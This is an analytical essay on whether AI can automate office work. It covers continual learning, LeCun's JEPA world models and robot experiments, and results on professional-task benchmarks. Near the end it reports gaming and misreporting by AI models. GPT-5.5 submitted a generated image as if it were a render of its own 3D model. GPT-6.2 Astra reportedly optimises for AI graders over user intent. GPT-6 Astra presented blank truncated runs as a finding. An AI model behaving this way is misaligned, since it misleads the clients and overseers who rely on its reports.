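Dorovatas and colleagues argue that a long context window alone is not enough, and that constantly updating the weights causes too much forgetting. Rare updates reduce the risks of forgetting and plasticity loss but do not remove them. The proposal is plausible, but they are arguing for a research programme and report no experiment with a complete system.

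The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* explains why training alone would not be enough. In its hypothetical example, Anthropic trains a new model every month on successful coding sessions. This would improve the model's general knowledge, which the essay calls its "world model" (a looser use of the term than LeCun's). But the model would not learn the current state of its own work, which exists only in the context window. Monthly training might teach an agent how to settle disputes with suppliers, but not that Marlow promised yesterday to send a corrected invoice.

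The essay concludes that monthly training cannot fully automate jobs. That would follow if agents had no other way to track their work, but a list of open disputes works well, and human clerks depend on such lists too. Knowledge too subtle to write down, such as a client's unspoken preferences, is harder to handle because there may also be too few examples to train on.

### Whether frontier models are still Transformers

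Sparse attention saves computation by comparing each new token with only some of the earlier ones, such as the most recent few thousand, instead of all of them. Linear attention merges the keys and values of all earlier tokens into one table of fixed size:

M(t) = M(t−1) + K(t)ᵀ V(t)

The model adds each new key and value to the table M and reads from it with a query. The computation per token no longer grows with the length of the text, but entries with similar keys blur together. If the model stores both 30 days and 14 days for Marlow under nearly the same key, it reads back a mixture. Some versions reduce this by removing the old value before writing the new one. Hybrid models combine linear layers with ordinary attention layers, which recall details more exactly.

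Developers released large models of these kinds in 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2 uses sparse attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses linear attention in three of every four layers. Strictly speaking, "Transformers alone" no longer describes all the leading open models, although these two still contain attention layers and learn by next-token prediction.

Most of these changes are best understood as efficiency gains. They let a model read longer texts for the same money, and some also improve its accuracy. In the comparison by Behrouz and colleagues, two hybrids other than Titans averaged 51.0% and 51.4%, against 48.6% for the Transformer. A better training recipe can produce similar gains. Behrouz and colleagues also prove that Titans can solve some problems a Transformer cannot in a single pass, but Transformers can get around that limit by writing out their reasoning.

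For the dispute over continual learning, whether a model's weights retain what it learns matters more than whether its architecture changes. Hybrid attention changes the architecture but leaves the weights fixed during use. Test-time training updates the weights of a standard Transformer, and if a developer saved those updates between sessions, the model would be learning on the job. The case for learning in the weights therefore does not depend on replacing the Transformer.

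## LeCun's case for world models: the argument, the architecture and the experiments

Yann LeCun thinks predicting the next word is the wrong training task. He would instead train models on video and other sensor data until they can predict what will happen in the world, including the results of their own actions. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 and founded a company, AMI Labs, to pursue this idea.

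### The argument

LeCun has made his case in many lectures and interviews. Put as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. An intelligent agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, because otherwise it cannot plan.
2. People and animals learn to do this mainly by watching the world and acting in it, and text contains only a small part of what they learn.
3. Language models learn to continue text, which does not teach them to predict what an action will do.
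4. Training them on video in the same way would not solve the problem, because nobody can predict every detail of continuous, noisy data.
5. Human-like intelligence also needs a lasting memory, which language models lack.

LeCun concludes that scaling language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In a lecture at Brown, he said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

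That claim is plausible for a robot carrying a glass, but it seems too strong for office software. Before deleting a database column, an agent built on a reasoning model can write out which reports depend on it, which is a prediction of the kind LeCun describes, made in words. The agent can also test the command on a copy of the database.

LeCun has stated his conclusion with varying strength. At Brown, he called the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS". Two months later, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he conceded that better language models could be one path but called it "kind of a slow way", Observer reported. The milder claim is much easier to defend, and it is compatible with language models automating a great deal of work before anything replaces them.

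### A child's eyes and the world's text

LeCun supports the premise about text with a calculation. At the RAISE Summit in July 2026, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The calculation compares bytes:

Text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10^14 bytes

Vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

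Reading the text at 250 words a minute without a break would take a person about 170,000 years. The 16,000 hours are how long a four-year-old has been awake, at 11 hours a day. The figure of 2 million bytes a second is based on assuming that each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying about one byte a second.

The two totals are practically equal. If a token takes four bytes instead of three, the text total is slightly larger. LeCun's point still holds, because a child sees as many bytes in only four years as nearly all the usable text on the internet contains.

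A larger problem is that byte counts do not measure learning. A child who looks at a blank wall for ten minutes takes in 1.2 billion bytes, as many as in 400 million tokens of text. LeCun has replied that this redundancy is useful, because a system can learn to predict a signal only if its parts depend on one another. He is right, but the byte count still measures the material available to learn from, not how much is learned. In 2024, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour reflects only about 10 bits of information per second, which comes to 72 megabytes over four years. That rate is less than a millionth of the rate of visual input, though it measures behaviour and so is no better as a measure of learning.

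The comparison also assumes that visual experience matters for the abilities in question. People who have been blind from birth work as lawyers, programmers and civil servants, so office work does not require the 10^14 bytes of visual data in LeCun's calculation. This does not show that text alone is enough, because blind people also have touch, hearing and a lifetime of acting in the world. A four-year-old who has seen all of those bytes still cannot prepare a tax return, a skill people learn later, largely from text and from colleagues.

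### How JEPA works

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture as part of a larger design for autonomous agents. Suppose that a camera films a hand pushing a cup across a table. Call the video so far x and the next moment of video y. Training then works as follows:

1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns x into a vector s(x), its representation.
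2. Another encoder turns y into a representation s(y).
3. A predictor takes s(x), along with any action a, and estimates s(y).
4. Training adjusts the networks to make the estimate closer to s(y).

The error is therefore a distance between two representations:

error = D(s(y), P(s(x), a, z))

P is the predictor and D is the distance. The extra input z represents whatever x does not determine, such as whether a car at a fork will turn left or right. The predictor can produce several possible futures from the same x when z is varied.

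The network doesn't have to reproduce the video, so the encoders can discard the reflections on the cup and the grain of the table, and keep the cup's position and speed, which are more useful for predicting what happens next. Nobody labels these quantities, so the encoders have to learn to extract them during training.

Predicting pixels is harder than predicting text. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left will be 1 if the ball is there and 0 if it is not. A model that minimises its average squared error does best by predicting 0.5, so it draws a faint ball on both sides. A language model avoids this problem by giving "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each, which is feasible because its vocabulary might have only 100,000 tokens. A small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and no computer could list a probability for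 every possible picture. LeCun thinks this is why a method that works for text does not work for video. *World Models* (2026), a survey, accordingly treats JEPA as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning, in which the model learns which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

The blur is less of a problem than it was in 2022, because newer video generators produce one sharp possible future at a time. But they still have to compute every leaf and reflection, even when a robot's plan doesn't depend on them.

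### How training prevents collapse

The four steps allow an easy solution in which the model learns nothing. If both encoders output the vector (0, 0) for every input and the predictor always outputs (0, 0), the error is zero. Researchers call this representation collapse. A language model cannot collapse in this way, because training cannot change its target, the next word in the text.

One remedy uses a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The main encoder processes x, and the copy processes y. The copy's weights are a running average of the main encoder's weights, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the error. This usually works, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that theorists have only a limited understanding of it.

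Maes and colleagues, who include LeCun, use a more direct method. They add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × SIGReg

SIGReg is a penalty that measures how far the representations of many different inputs depart from a bell curve in all directions. Each representation has 192 numbers, which makes this difficult to check directly. The software therefore projects the representations onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each one form a bell curve. If every input has the same representation, the values along each direction are identical and fail the test. The constant λ, normally 0.1, is the only setting that needs much tuning, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

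### Planning with a world model

A trained JEPA can choose actions by trying them out in its predictions. A robot needs a picture of its current situation and a picture of the goal. The encoder turns both into representations. For any proposed sequence of actions, the predictor estimates where the sequence would lead, and the software computes a cost:

cost = |predicted final representation − goal representation|²

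It then searches for the best sequence of actions. In LeWorldModel, the software draws 300 random sequences, keeps the 30 that score best, and draws 300 new ones that resemble those. It repeats this for up to 30 rounds, comparing as many as 9,000 sequences. The robot carries out the resulting plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

A language-model agent's loop does not require it to make a prediction before each action, though the model may still make one in its written reasoning.

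LeCun's 2022 design went further than any of the published experiments below. It included built-in drives, a learned estimate of future costs, and several levels of planning. In an example he often uses, a person in New York who wants to be in Paris plans to get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up from a chair. The models in the experiments plan at a single level, use a goal picture in place of drives, and leave out the input z.

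### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

The best-known test of the idea is Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained an encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. The model received clips with patches missing and predicted the representations of those patches. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The data included the arm's movements, but no description of the task or indication of whether the arm succeeded.

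The researchers tested this version, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitation. Octo's developers had trained it on more than a million robot recordings, and the researchers trained it further on the same collection of robot video. Each figure below is an average over ten attempts in each laboratory.

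| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 10% | 65% |

The success rates are imprecise because each task had only 20 attempts. The 65% for grasping a cup, for example, is compatible with a true rate of about 41% to 85%. But the advantage over Octo is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

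People also did the arm's longer-range planning for the pick-and-place tasks by giving it three pictures in order: the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move.

Assran and colleagues also compared JEPA with pixel prediction. They adapted Cosmos, a video-generation model from Nvidia, to the same robot data and used it for planning. With both models, planning covered only one action ahead. In one laboratory, Cosmos never completed a pick-and-place task, while V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded 80% of the time with a cup and 50% with a box. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even though it evaluated ten times as many candidate actions. At those speeds, planning a task with 18 actions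 takes 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2-AC. These results support LeCun's claim that predicting every detail is wasteful. However, the researchers believed theirs was the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, so specialists in video generation might get better results from it.

V-JEPA 2 also did well at predicting people's actions. In a test on kitchen videos, the model was given clips that ended one second before a new action began, and it produced five guesses at each action. The five guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action. The previous best system, built on a language model with 8 billion weights, reached 27.6%. Even a V-JEPA 2 encoder with 300 million weights scored 32.7%. Accuracy fell when the model predicted further ahead.

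These results are good by the standards of robotics research in 2025, but they weaken the comparison with a child. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has spent awake, and its robot arm still failed to grasp a cup about a third of the time. So the amount of visual data cannot be the main reason that children learn so well. Children also act while they watch, which may matter more.

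Errors add up in these models too. To look several steps ahead, a planner has to feed the model's predictions back into it, and Assran and colleagues report that accuracy declines with this repeated use. LeCun has long objected that language models have the same problem. In both cases, the practical remedy is to check the actual situation often and start again from there.

V-JEPA 2 still uses Transformers for both its encoder and its predictor, and its scores rose as the researchers increased the number of weights and training videos. LeCun mainly rejects language models' training task. If he is right, the successful system could still be a scaled Transformer, though not a language model.

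### LeWorldModel and later work

LeWorldModel showed in March 2026 that a JEPA can be small. It has 15 million weights, learns directly from raw images and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It represents each frame with one vector of 192 numbers, while DINO-WM, an older rival, uses many vectors per frame. LeWorldModel can therefore finish a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

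Maes and colleagues tested it in four simulated environments. It did best on the harder ones, but not on all of them:

- In Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, its success rate was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the closest earlier method. It also beat DINO-WM.
- In Reacher, where an arm with two joints has to reach a target, it beat both rivals.
- In a task where an arm moves a cube in three dimensions, DINO-WM was slightly better, possibly because its encoder had already learned from about 124 million images.
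- In the simplest environment, where a dot moves between two rooms, both rivals did better. The researchers suspect that SIGReg forces too much variety on such a simple world.

One test of what the model had learned about physics compared its predictions with what happened next. The prediction error jumped when an object suddenly appeared in a different place. When an object only changed colour, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Low sensitivity to colour is sensible for pushing blocks, but a robot that sorts parts by colour would need a different encoder.

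These experiments tested planning only over short horizons. Each goal was a situation that occurred 25 time steps later in a recording, and each plan covered 25 time steps. Maes and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest models with several levels, which LeCun had already proposed in 2022. A follow-up, *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), appeared in June. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from LeCun's circle in late May prove the JEPA target and show that current models remain brittle. A proof about the training target would make the method more trustworthy, but it would not let a model plan further ahead.

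### AMI Labs

AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the company starts with fundamental research and should not be expected to release a product in three months. Its first partner is Nabla, a French health technology company that LeBrun co-founded. AMI Labs also intends to work in industrial process control, automation, wearable devices and robotics, according to Observer.

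AMI Labs does not appear to have released a model by September 2026. It had planned to publish open-source code, but by then it had become a leading example of secrecy in the field, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article. LeWorldModel came from researchers at universities and Samsung, so it is not evidence of what AMI Labs has built. Until the company publishes results, its funding shows only that investors think the idea is worth trying.

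LeCun said at Brown that, "at the very best", researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards human intelligence.

The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that lasting memory is one of the company's stated aims, but the published JEPA models have even less of it than language models do. V-JEPA 2's robot predictor was trained on four-second clips, LeWorldModel's predictor uses at most three past frames, and the weights of both stay fixed during planning. LeCun, Dupoux and Malik have proposed how a system might direct its own learning, but they have not built one. JEPA in its current form would not help an employer whose agent forgets what it agreed with a supplier in March.

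### World models that generate pictures

Other companies are building world models that do predict pixels. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene from a text description and lets a user walk around in it for a few minutes. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, introduced Atlas in September 2026. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes the model as a Transformer that works with text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes, and can generate up to a minute of video with exact control of the camera. World Labs also reports that Atlas improves with more training compute and expects this to continue.

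If that expectation is correct, LeCun's premise about noisy data becomes harder to defend, because a scaled Transformer would learn to predict details that he considers unpredictable. But a model that generates convincing images may still be unable to plan. A generated room can look right even if the model would be wrong about which shelf collapses under a heavy box.

Stronger evidence comes from Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025. They trained a generative world model on recordings of Minecraft, then trained an agent entirely inside that model's predictions. The agent then found diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in only a small fraction of its attempts. This task is far longer than any that a JEPA completed in the experiments above. But Minecraft is simpler than a real kitchen, so the result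 doesn't show which approach is better for robots.

### World models inside language models

LeCun's argument also depends on language models lacking world models of their own. Designers do not build one in, but training might produce one anyway, because keeping track of a situation helps a model predict the next word. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a small Transformer called Othello-GPT. They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. After training, only about one in 10,000 of the moves it proposed was illegal.

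The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to work out the contents of each square from the model's internal vectors, and the probes were right about 98% of the time. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers altered the vectors to turn a black disc into a white one. The model began to propose moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had been using an internal board to choose its moves. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard repeated the test with seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

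Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a less encouraging result in 2025. They trained a Transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted future positions very accurately. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had learned this law, it should have been easy to adapt it to predict forces. After further training on that task, the model gave wrong forces. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its answers, they got nonsensical laws, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. In a smaller test, leading language models of 2025 did no better.

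The two results are compatible. In Othello, a model cannot tell which moves are legal without knowing what is on the board, so training it to predict moves rewards it for tracking the board. A planet's path is a smooth curve, and a model can continue the curve without computing any force. A model trained to predict seems to learn what it needs to predict its training data well, which is sometimes less than the law behind the data. JEPA might have the same weakness, since it also learns by prediction. Maes and colleagues probed LeWorldModel for positions, angles and speeds, but not for laws.

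An incomplete world model matters most when circumstances change. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It gave valid directions nearly 100% of the time, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. Similarly, a model might process expense claims correctly under familiar procedures but make mistakes as soon as one form goes out of use.

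The models in these studies were mostly small and answered without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, achieved with its earlier reasoning preserved, is more favourable to language models. The model could hardly have mastered unfamiliar games so efficiently without predicting the effects of its actions. But the games have exact states, so they do not test whether a model can handle the continuous, noisy data that LeCun considers the real difficulty.

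### What follows for office work

LeCun accepts that language models are useful for work with symbols. He told Wired that they are "becoming really good at generating code", The News International reports. According to Observer, he says that data from cameras, robots and other sensors are messier and harder to predict than language. Mathematics, like code, consists of exact symbols, so the recent results in mathematics are compatible with his position.

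Much office work is on the symbolic side of this line. The table sorts some examples by how far LeCun's argument seems to apply to them.

| Work | What the worker deals with | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices, keeping accounts | Text and numbers | Hardly |
| Writing software | Code | Hardly |
| Drafting and checking contracts | Text | Hardly, except for predicting how a clause will work out |
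| Assessing crash damage, reading medical scans | Photographs, video, scans | Partly |
| Running a chemical plant from a control room | Continuous sensor readings | Strongly |
| Negotiating, managing a team | Conversation and people's reactions | To the need for prediction, but not to the type of data |

JEPA might even work less well than a language model for invoices. It is designed to ignore details that are hard to predict, such as the position of each blade of grass. On an invoice from a new supplier, the digits of the bank account number are about the least predictable details on the page, so this training would do little to make the encoder preserve them. Yet one wrong digit can send the money to the wrong place. A language model is better suited to copying an account number because it learns to predict exact tokens.

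Images and sensor readings matter for full automation because radiologists and control-room operators, who work at a screen, count as white-collar workers. If scaled language models cannot learn to read such data reliably, they will fall short of full automation, even if they can do all the work of an accounts department. Today's leading models accept images, and some accept video, so the question is how reliably they can come to read them.

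A separate vision model could fill the gap. Assran and colleagues connected their V-JEPA 2 encoder to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size, scoring 84.0% on the PerceptionTest benchmark. An insurer could use a system like that to assess crash damage and use the language model for correspondence. LeCun would then be right that language models alone are not enough, but the claims handler's job could still disappear.

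It is less clear how far LeCun's argument covers work that depends on people's reactions. A manager who wants to move a difficult employee to another team has to predict what the employee, the new team and the old one will do over several months, so his premise that planning requires prediction clearly applies. But novels, letters, court records and office emails describe how people react to one another in great detail, so text may be a better source than video for learning to predict these reactions. The JEPA experiments don't test this kind of prediction. The closest is V-JEPA 2's test on kitchen videos, where the model had to predict what a cook would do one second later.

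## Tests on real professional tasks

The most direct way to measure how much office work a model can do is to give it some and have professionals judge the results. Scores on such tests vary widely. On one, models already came close to experienced professionals in 2025. On another, the best model as of November 2026 still fails more than half of the projects, though it passes about sixteen times as many as the best agent did a year earlier.

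### Single work products: GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on bounded tasks that each end in one piece of work. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compare the model's product with a human expert's without knowing which is which. A model as good as the expert should win about 50% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie.

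Patwardhan and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 were approaching the experts' quality and that scores were rising at a roughly steady rate. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2. Without a starting score, this gain does not show how often the model matches a professional.

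The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version and publishes Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These ratings compare the models only with each other, so they don't measure whether either model is better than the experts.

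### Whole freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses harder tasks, each a complete freelance project. The organisers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork and kept 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. One client wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, to fit a supplied voice recording. Another supplied a scanned plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom.

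The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver everything the freelancer delivered. Three trained evaluators compare the two versions. The agent passes if a majority think its work meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Agents were failing nearly every task at the time, though, and evaluators who reject almost everything will agree even if they would differ on close cases.

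The July 2026 results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The 10 November leaderboard results come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report by Welingelichte Kringen.

| Date | Model or agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
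| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Fable 5.2's score corresponds to about 99 of the 240 projects. Sampling error is roughly six points either way, so chance does not explain its lead. GPT-6.2 Astra is missing because OpenAI released it a week later.

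The Center for AI Safety says that the best score doubles every three months. This fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is about four doublings. One more doubling would bring the score to 83%, and it could not double again because the maximum is 100%. The Center also suggests that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, which Welingelichte Kringen rightly treats as a forecast.

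The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects changes in the test set-up as well as in the models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with 24 hours, a graphics chip where needed and a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional applications. It had also added a second agent, a critic that opens each deliverable, checks it against the brief and sends it back for revision. The Center says the critic improves results but does not give a score for agents working without it. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is better evidence about the models, if both ran in the same set-up.

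An AI model can pass a project without saving the client money. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project in July, each project that passed would have cost $949, including the money spent on failures, while clients had paid freelancers $633 on average. The true cost was lower, because the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it. Fable 5.2 also fails less often. But a client would still have to pay someone to check which deliverables were good enough.

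### Professional services and computer use

In *APEX-Agents* (2026), Vidgen, Mann and colleagues tested agents on 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agents work in a simulated office with shared files and software. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which adapts the test to study agents' tools, describes typical tasks as reviewing a contract, valuing a company in a spreadsheet and reconciling survey data. In that version, a language model checks the result against a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if the result meets every one.

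At launch in January 2026, the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt. That score is out of date, because every model on the original leaderboard now has successors. Mercor, the company behind the test, ran Claude Fable 5 on it in June. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports a score of 65.5%, but that score is from a separate test of software engineering and does not cover banking, consulting and legal tasks.

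*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether an agent can operate a computer through a long piece of work. It has 108 desktop workflows, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. To complete the final product, the agent has to carry information between applications, consult earlier records and cope with changes. Software then checks the state the agent left the computer in.

The result depends heavily on how the checks are combined into a score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports both a binary score, which counts only finished workflows, and a partial score. If every workflow has ten checks and an agent always passes exactly seven, its partial score is 70% and its binary score is 0%. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 72.9% for Fable 5.1 without specifying the kind of score, so these figures do not establish that either model finishes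 nearly three-quarters of the workflows.

### Why scores differ so much

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap between OpenAI's test and the Remote Labor Index to the content and context of the tasks. The content is very different, because the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of animation, product design and architecture, which require an agent to use graphical software and judge whether the result looks right. Agents do best on its sound effects, logos, written reports and data searches. They have the most trouble when many files have to be consistent with each other, as in the drawings of a house. An insurance office does very little design work of this kind, so the share of insurance work Fable 5.2 could do may be higher or lower than its 41.3%.

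Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they received more context, more time to reason and more scaffolding, but someone has to assemble that context. In GDPval, a professional has already decided what the product should be, whereas an employee often has to find out which file is current and what the manager really wants before starting. A test that supplies this information leaves out part of the work.

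On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success rate did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything it rose slightly. The Center for AI Safety therefore concludes that METR's time horizon does not fit this kind of work. In July, agents still could not do some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, though they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This counts against a simple version of the argument from compounding errors. It doesn't refute the argument, because human hours are a poor measure of how many steps an agent takes, and long projects may differ in type from short ones.

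Giving partial credit can make a large difference to a model's score. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from February 2026, one researcher tried to get the best agents to do his work, and they failed every task. By October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test on six models in November, and again none met the standard for an employee.

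Epoch's method makes it harder to tell when a model can do every task. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. If researchers drop each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain.

An agent can have a high partial score and a low pass rate because misses compound across criteria, just as errors compound across steps. With ten independent criteria, an agent that meets each one 65% of the time passes about 1% of projects. At 90% it passes 35%, and at 98% it passes 82%. By the same calculation, a rise from 84% to 92% in the chance of meeting each criterion would account for the difference between Fable 5.1's 17.9% and Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. This is only an illustration, because the evaluators judge each project as a whole. But it shows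 that the share of finished projects can jump without a sudden gain in ability, and that a long period near zero is weak evidence of a permanent barrier.

Results also depend on who checks the work. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The center adjusted the judge on earlier models until its overall pass rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. But on GPT-5.5, the judge passed 17.9% of projects where people passed 6.25%, and on Opus 4.8 it passed 18.8% where people passed 8.33%. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but its pass rates for these two newer models were more than double the human evaluators' rates.

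GPT-5.5's bathroom picture shows how this can happen. The client wanted a realistic image made from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead. A judge can detect the substitution only by opening and examining the 3D file, which requires computer skills that agents lack. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. If he is right, scores from automated graders will become less reliable as models improve.

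Even two scores on the same test may not be comparable. *Is Bash All You Need?* runs APEX-Agents with default reasoning settings and its own software, while the public leaderboard uses maximum reasoning. Most of the official OSWorld 2.0 baselines can only click and type on the screen, but LongHorizon-Harness also lets the agent run text commands, which often makes files easier to handle. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 in partial credit. According to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

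### Tracing one failure

For one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other language models, choosing the settings and interpreting the results. It set the token budget (the limit on how much a model may write) too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

The wrong setting was a mistake a human researcher might well make. Astra's more serious failure was not finding out why the answers were blank. A careful researcher would have opened a few of those runs, seen that they had hit the limit, raised it and started again. Astra seems to have gone straight from an unexpected result to an explanation that suited a research report.

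Lasting memory would not have prevented this error, because the setting and the blank answers were part of the same piece of work. A better model of the same kind might have avoided it, and so might a critic agent that inspected the runs as well as the report. If someone explained the mistake and Astra saved a note to check for cut-off runs, a later copy could avoid repeating it, but the note would have to be general enough to cover a similar mistake with a different setting.

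### Which failures memory would fix

Other reported failures can be sorted the same way, with varying confidence. For example, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can correctly identify a button and still miss it by a small distance.

| Reported failure | Most likely remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a graphic, despite many examples of Epoch's style | Better model | It had the examples and did not pick up the pattern |
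| Fable 5 gave a redesigned ring crude, rounded prongs | Better model, or a stricter critic | The design was otherwise much better than earlier ones |
| GPT-5.5 passed off a generated picture as a view of its own 3D model | Better training, and a checker who opens the files | The attractive picture hid work that it had failed to do |
| An agent clicks just beside the right button | Better vision, or text commands in place of clicking | The plan was correct |
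| An automated judge passed poor work | Changing the test | Human evaluators reached a different verdict |
| A house changes shape from one picture to the next | Unclear | The agent may have lost track of the design, lacked the skill to draw it consistently, or used an image tool that starts afresh each time |

Only the house might be a memory problem, and it concerns memory within a single project. Clearer cases are not expected, because each project on the Remote Labor Index starts with a new brief and no agent works for the same client twice, so the agent has no previous agreement to forget. An agent without any lasting memory could in principle score 100%, so these scores cannot settle the dispute between Patel, who thinks that learning on the job is essential, and those who think a long context is enough.

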